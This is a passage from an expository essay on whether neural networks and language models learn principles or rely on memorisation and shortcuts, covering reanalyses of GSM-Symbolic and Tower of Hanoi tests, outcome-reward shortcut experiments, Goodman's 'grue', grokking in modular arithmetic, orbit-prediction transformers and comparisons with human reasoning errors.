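They concluded that models probably match questions to patterns from their training data and cannot reason logically. They based this partly on how much scores varied between versions. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 points. But this much variation is normal for a model that is right 79% of the time. If it had an independent 79% chance on each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and the actual standard deviation was 3.0.

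The average drops are better evidence, though weaker than they look. All the models answered the same 100 original questions. If these happened to have easy numbers, every model would do worse on the new versions, even without having seen the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models with a statistical model that allows for this:

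log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original)

The effect b was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also had larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so a question with 44, 58 and 5 scores 4.1, and one with 440, 580 and 50 scores 7.1. The size of the numbers explained half of the significant drops that remained. For five of the eight models, the effect also lost significance under each of four other prompt formats.

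With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Phi-2's drop of almost 12 points remained significant with two of the other formats. Some small models probably depended on having seen the questions, but GPT-4o, which lost 0.1 points, shows no sign of this.

### Five small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses produced much larger drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Most of the models tested hardly improved when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

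This result looks like a shortcut. School problems rarely contain a number the solution doesn't need, so a model that uses every number will score well on ordinary tests. Contamination cannot explain the result, because the problems were new.

Some of the clauses may have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 repeat of the test with GPT-4o and two later models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where Mirzadeh and colleagues worked, had not released the original clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original test. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

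Since GPT-4o also had no clear drop on the 117 problems, the improvement comes from the choice of clauses rather than from newer models. That choice may have made the test too easy, because a language model picked the clauses and may have removed the ones that confuse language models, including some that people would easily have ignored. A second model used as a judge would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drop for those was also indistinguishable from zero. The repeat shows that current models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause. Testing whether they handle unclear ones worse than people do would require giving people the same problems.

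### The Illusion of Thinking

Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), several researchers from the same Apple team tested these models on puzzles, partly because they suspected that questions from maths tests had appeared in the training data. Models did worse on a 2025 school maths competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 one.

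The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero as the number of disks grew. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help.

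A tiny error rate per move can produce such a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, it completes the 127 moves for 7 disks 88% of the time, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks only 2% of the time. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the test measured how many moves a model could write out. It reported a preliminary trial in which models had to write a short program for 15 disks instead of listing the 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so with very high accuracy. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it.

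Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection about length in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, so the length of the answer cannot be the whole explanation.

They also found a serious mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. In it, N pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds k people, under rules about who may be left with whom. This is possible only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so the versions Shojaee and colleagues used with six or more pairs and a boat for three were impossible. On solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

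The Tower of Hanoi results show that the models of 2025 struggled to carry out a long procedure without a mistake. They are poor evidence that the models were relying on memorisation. The puzzle and its solution are all over the web, so a model that relied mainly on recall should have found it easier than most puzzles.

### Problems with no answer to recall

Unpublished problems are a better test of what a model can do without recall. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49. The researchers had at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

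A model that helps solve an open problem in mathematics cannot be recalling the answer, because nobody had one. As Marcus reported in November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with Claude's help. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened. One of the problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed must grow essentially with the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The model could not have reached this result by repeating the prevailing view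 in its training text.

The proofs may still combine known techniques, as most human proofs do. A model may have learned these techniques from its training data, but it had to find the combination that works.

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, measures how well a player adapts to something new. The player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to work out its rules and goal. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives Claude Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 79%.

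These scores are weaker evidence than the proofs. Once a test is public, developers can train on similar environments, as Sutskever suspected companies of doing with other tests. Results can also depend heavily on the software around a model, as the 30-point gap between the two setups shows. But practice on similar games does not teach a model the rules of a new one, so earning these scores requires some generalisation, even if only to games of the same kind.

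### Work without an answer key

Models do less well on work that has no single right answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Epoch found that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. It found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

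GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Epoch's graders gave Astra an average of 65% on the real tasks, 17 points less than Fable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

One explanation is that success depends on automatic checking. A program can check sums, code or formal proofs millions of times during training, and it can identify failed attempts when the model is in use. Nobody can check research reports with so little effort. Alpöge's proof fits this explanation because, as Marcus pointed out, the work relied on the proof checker Lean. Epoch's finding that models stop after their first attempt also fits, because without a checker they have little evidence that they need a second.

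Comparing maths problems with open-ended tasks cannot isolate the effect of automatic checking, because open-ended tasks are also longer, depend on knowledge of a particular organisation, and are held to a standard that is hard to state. In the physics test, the supposed answer key was wrong in places, and the model still got those calculations right. Automatic checking probably explains much of where models are strong, but rewarding a model for solving millions of practice problems does not give it the answer to an open one, so what it learned has to carry over. Epoch's results suggest that this happens far more readily within mathematics and similar fields than from those fields to research judgement.

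### Rewarding only the final answer

Automatic checking often covers only the final answer, so a model can earn the reward with a rule that happens to give the right answer for the wrong reason. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, give a theoretical argument that training will favour such rules when they are easier to learn than real reasoning. Let η be the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ the smallest average loss it causes on the rest. Then

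loss on the new distribution ≥ (1 − η)δ

The result does not depend on the number of training examples, so more problems of the same types will not help. But it follows almost directly from its assumptions, which are that the shortcut alone predicts the reward on the training problems and that the model ends up using only the shortcut. Experiments are needed to test whether real training works this way.

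Chen and colleagues took 472 problems from a standard maths test and had another model rewrite them with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. They compared models rewarded during training for the final answer with models rewarded for each step.

| Model | Final-answer reward: usual rules | Final-answer reward: altered rules | Step reward: usual rules | Step reward: altered rules |
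|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

The two kinds of training differed by less than 2 points with the usual rules but by 15 to 30 points with altered rules, so an ordinary test would not have shown the larger difference. Models trained on final answers often restated the new rule correctly but then calculated in the old order.

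The usual order of operations is an odd example of a shortcut, because it is the correct rule everywhere outside this test. The experiment measures whether a model can stop using a familiar rule when told to, which is a narrower ability than reasoning. It also compares the two rewards only with each other, not with scores from before the training, so it cannot show whether rewarding final answers created the problem or just failed to remove it.

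Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, planted shortcuts in the training data of a tiny model with 3.2 million parameters. In one task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed a simpler rule, whether the first number is at least 5. Across three such tasks, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on test data that followed the true rule, and filtering the training data raised this to 74.7%. The model was trained on given answers (supervised training), so the experiment shows that language models can learn planted shortcuts, but not that rewards produce them.

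Whether rewarding only final answers leads to a shortcut can depend on how much reasoning a model may write during training, as Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations, rewarding only correct answers, and also tested it on arithmetic expressions, which were not in this training. Accuracy on polynomials stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens per problem, while accuracy on arithmetic kept rising up to the largest limit they tried, 4,096 tokens. The difference remained when every version could write 4,096 tokens during the test, so it came from the training.

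The training records contain a possible explanation. With a limit of 128 or 256 tokens, the model earned almost no reward for a long time. Then its answers suddenly became shorter and its reward began to rise. It had learned to answer polynomial problems using few intermediate steps, which helped less with arithmetic. With the largest limit, its answers grew longer throughout training.

Xue and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why more steps could help. Suppose the true rule moves three points in a circle: 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. Training shows only the first two moves. A learner that answers in one step can send 2 anywhere and still fit the training data. A second learner must reach every answer by applying the same step four times. Three steps of the true rule bring each point back to where it started, so four steps have the same effect as one, and the true rule still fits.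 No other rule can both fit the training data and result from repeating a step four times. For example, a rule that sends 2 back to 1 swaps 1 and 2, but any step that swaps two points puts them back after four applications. Repeating a step therefore acts as an inductive bias that selects the right rule, although both learners fit the training data perfectly.

This theory covers simple models, and Xue and colleagues do not claim that longer reasoning removes every shortcut. The shortcuts in their experiment and in Chen and colleagues' differ from overfitting in the strict sense, because these shortcuts work on new problems of the kind used in training. The measurements show that a reward for final answers can leave a model with a narrow method. They do not show how often this happens in the models that proved new theorems, because none of the models in these experiments has more than 8 billion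 parameters.

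## What generalisation means and what learning a principle would be

Critics who say neural networks fail to generalise often have a different test in mind from researchers who report success. Classifying new photographs from the same camera is one kind of generalisation, and working out the rules of an unfamiliar game is another. The choice of test also affects what counts as learning a principle.

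### Five tests for one network

Suppose a network takes an image of a handwritten sum, such as 23 + 45, and outputs the answer. A hundred people wrote the sums in its training set, and none of these sums has a 7 and an 8 in the same column. Researchers could test the network in at least five ways.

| What changes | Test | A network that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | New sums by the same writers | One that memorised the training images |
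| A few faint pixels | The same sums after a tiny, well-chosen change | One that reads digits partly from faint patterns |
| The source | Sums by other people, in pencil | One that relies on the hundred writers' habits |
| The combination of familiar parts | Sums with a 7 and an 8 in the same column | One that stored a result for each pair of digits it saw |
| The task | Subtraction, after a few examples | One that can only add |

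A network that reads digits perfectly and has stored results for 98 of the 100 possible pairs would pass the first three tests but fail the fourth, because it has no entry for 7 + 8 or 8 + 7.

The tests become more ambitious down the table, but a model can pass a later one and fail an earlier one. CLIP performs better than most models on images from new sources, yet tiny changes to an image can still make it misclassify. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported for networks trained on true labels are compatible with the failure of Marcus's networks, because the first result comes from the first kind of test and the second from the fourth. Marcus's networks failed because their training data included the digit 1 in other positions but never at the end of a number.

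Chollet (2019) sorts generalisation into levels in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known source, including variations that the developers anticipated. Broad generalisation means handling a category of related tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw, such as those a robot would meet when making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of this outside biology.

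Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. Developers who know the tasks in advance can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, which is why ARC-AGI-3 puts its players in unfamiliar games. In Chollet's sense, a sorting program proved correct does not generalise at all, because nothing about its inputs is uncertain. But if any program contains the principle of sorting, this one does, so a system can have a principle without generalising in this sense.

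### Why data alone cannot settle the rule

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue" to show that the same evidence can support conflicting rules. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2030. Examining more emeralds before then would not help us choose between the rules.

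Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date.

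David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem makes a similar point about learning methods. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) state it loosely in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, saying that no method does better than another on average if any function could have generated the data. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, and the training set gives the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, any prediction about an unseen input is right in two of them, so every method averages 50% on the unseen inputs, even one that predicts the opposite of whatever the data suggest.

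Real tasks are not a random draw from all possible functions, so some learning methods do better than others because of their inductive bias. No learner can infer a principle from the data alone, so this limit is not a fault specific to neural networks. A critic has to show that a network's inductive bias is wrong for the task, or that a person's is better. Goodman's own solution relied on how people had used words in the past, rather than on a fact about emeralds. He argued that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in more successful predictions.

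### When the shortest rule is the shortcut

The shortest rule that fits the training data may not be the true one, so finding it may not amount to learning the principle. Theory does support a preference for short rules when the new data come from the same source as the training data. The bound that Wilson cites guarantees a low error in that case for a short rule that fits enough data, but it doesn't cover data from other sources.

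*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of 0s and 1s. The true rule accepts a string if it consists of some 0s followed by equally many 1s. The training set contains all 31 strings of up to four digits, including the empty one, and the true rule accepts only 01 and 0011. The rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else" also fits all 31, and it can be shorter than the true rule, which has to check the order of the digits and compare two counts. A learner that prefers the shortest rule would then choose the two-string rule and wrongly reject 000111.

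The list makes no mistakes on strings of up to four digits, so a test set of such strings would show no gap. Longer training strings can change which rule is shortest. Writing out every accepted string of up to 2m digits takes m(m + 1) digits, which is 42 at m = 6 and 56 at m = 7. If the true rule took 50 characters, the list would be shorter up to m = 6 but longer at m = 7. A learner trained on all 32,767 strings of up to 14 digits would therefore select the true rule over the list.

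A random sample of those strings would be much less useful, because the true rule accepts only seven of them. A sample of 1,000 has about an 81% chance of containing none of the seven. The rule "reject everything" would then fit the whole sample and be wrong on only 0.02% of new strings from the same source.

Yang and colleagues also tested small transformers on nested calculations that keep only the last digit of each result, such as add(square(double(2)), 1). Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model wrote every step into a single growing text and could read all of it. The other, a recursive model, started a new text for each subproblem and had access only to that text. Both trained on calculations of up to 595 tokens and got 99.6% right on new ones in the upper half of that range. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the limit, the recursive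 model still got 99.6% right, but the single-text model got 14.2%.

To find out what the failing model had learned, they planted a shortcut in training by making a value from deep inside the calculation always equal the final answer. When the two values no longer matched, the model that could see the whole text was right 7.0% of the time and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see that value, was right 87.3% of the time.

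The recursive model's designers built in the knowledge of which text mattered, so the model did not learn it. The string example also assumes an ideal learner that always finds the shortest rule, but gradient descent doesn't always find it. The example still refutes the reply. Whether the shortest rule is the principle depends on the training examples.

### Adding around a clock

Saying that a network has learned a principle may mean that its answers stay right when conditions change, that it can use what it learned for new tasks, or that it computes the answer in the right way. Arithmetic on a clock is a good test case because researchers can check every possible input. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, which mathematicians call addition modulo 12.

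In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the table for such operations. The networks fitted their training examples early but solved other problems only much later, a delay the researchers called grokking. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run with division modulo 97. The network got at least 99% of the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on held-out problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then reached 99% after about 79,000.

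For most of that run, the network had clearly memorised its training examples without generalising. More training on the same examples then led it to generalise, which stopping early would have prevented.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network adds. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the size of the clock and k is a whole number that emerges in training. It then combines the angles with identities from school trigonometry:

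cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer off by one still scores 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of k. For k = 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61.

According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this mechanism formed gradually while the memorised answers still interfered with it. Accuracy on new problems then jumped as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers because they were the more complex solution.

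The finished network correctly computes all 12,769 sums modulo 113, and researchers can trace how it does so. It has learned modular addition by the standards of stable answers and correct mechanism, but it has learned rather little by the standard of transfer because, unlike a child who understands clocks, it cannot add on a clock with 100 hours without further training.

One problem with the mechanism standard is that there may be several correct ways to compute the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which networks trained with different settings learned different circuits for the same sums.

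Researchers can also miss a mechanism that a network uses. Networks that do modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method than those that do modular addition, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed one with a tool suited to multiplication. The network turned multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

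### Orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues tested transfer in a case where a model's predictions are nearly perfect. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should need little help, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance r between them:

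F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's outputs, and it found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

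They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models trained to predict moves chose legal ones about 90% of the time or more. When one of these models had to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had kept the information its training task required and lost other details.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit result to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the model had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of positions was too distorted to give accurate distances, which the force law requires.

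Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the models received. They then used linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The models given 100 positions made better predictions.

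The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that predicts well from two positions must therefore compute the acceleration or something equivalent, and the acceleration is proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the transfer test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between a feature being readable from a network and the network using it to produce its output. Probes alone establish only that the feature is readable.

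Liu and colleagues describe the model that fits ellipses as a curve-fitter that effectively memorises its training distribution. That seems too harsh, because Kepler's ellipses are a real law of planetary motion and describe every orbit in that distribution, including ones the model wasn't trained on. Newton's law is the deeper principle because it also covers comets that escape the sun, falling apples and tides, but nothing in a training set of closed orbits favours it over Kepler's.

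### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that only one of two networks could have learned the principle even if both give identical answers to every possible input. Their example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. They took a network that draws a nearly symmetrical skull and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same skull.

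The two pictures look the same, but the networks produce them differently. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and both halves of the face come from the same units. In the trained network, nothing is symmetrical until the last layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network produces only meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means ideas that should be separate interfere with one another.

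Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They say that its separate ways of counting may have merged, or that its training may simply have included more examples covering such cases. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test from a model's answers, since both right and wrong answers are compatible with it.

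The comparison between the two skull networks is also uneven. The bred network descends from a long line of networks that produced other pictures, and those pictures were symmetrical well before they looked like skulls. The trained network was fitted to a single picture, and nothing in its training required it to produce others. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions for Picbreeder images if the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range.

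Transformers can learn to represent independent processes separately without special help. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated text from five independent hidden processes, combining their outputs into single tokens that did not reveal the five parts. Tracking every combination of the processes' states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. These data are artificial and divide cleanly into parts, so the experiment refutes only the general claim that gradient descent produces tangled representations.

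Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original hypothesis, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to be easy to compress. On division modulo 97, this cut the number of steps before grokking by a factor of about 12. How a network organises what it learns can therefore affect how soon it generalises, and training can improve that organisation. Nobody has yet shown how much of this applies to large language models.

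### The human standard

Most of these judgements compare what a network learned with what a person would have learned. The comparison is most doubtful for patterns that people cannot see, such as the faint patterns Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that such patterns may be real and useful even though people cannot understand them. In 2018, for instance, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors did not know how to do.

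Buckner cautions that some patterns that predict well may be artefacts, produced by the way a network processes its input, so we should not trust them all. An artefact can still carry information once people understand where it comes from. For example, the Doppler effect changes the pitch of a siren as an ambulance passes, although the siren itself does not change, and astronomers use the same effect to measure how fast stars move. In Goodman's terms, we have to work out which of a network's patterns we can safely project onto new cases, and the fact that people cannot see a pattern does not settle whether it is safe to project.

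In *Beyond generalization* (2023), Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on a modifier. For the pneumonia network, the target could be its accuracy and the modifier the hospital that supplies the X-rays. A claim that a network is "robust" or "brittle" is incomplete unless it names both. The same is true of claims about human vision, which withstands tiny pixel changes but not every other change. For example, a photographed face looks grotesque when its eyes and mouth are turned upside down, but people hardly notice the change if the whole photograph is upside down too.

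A claim that a network has learned a principle needs the same detail. It should specify which answers need to stay correct and under which changes. The clock network has learned the principle if the changes are new pairs of numbers, but not if they include new clocks. Looking inside a network can help predict how it will behave under untested changes, but its use of angles would be an odd reason to deny that it had learned to add.

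People also take shortcuts. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many, including some who had studied physics, drew a curve, although the ball moves in a straight line once it leaves the tube. People with this belief can still catch a ball, so they too predict motion well without having the right law. Someone who answers "10 cents" often knows enough algebra to find the right answer but didn't use it, just as a network that classifies a duck by the water behind it has often also learned the duck's shape.
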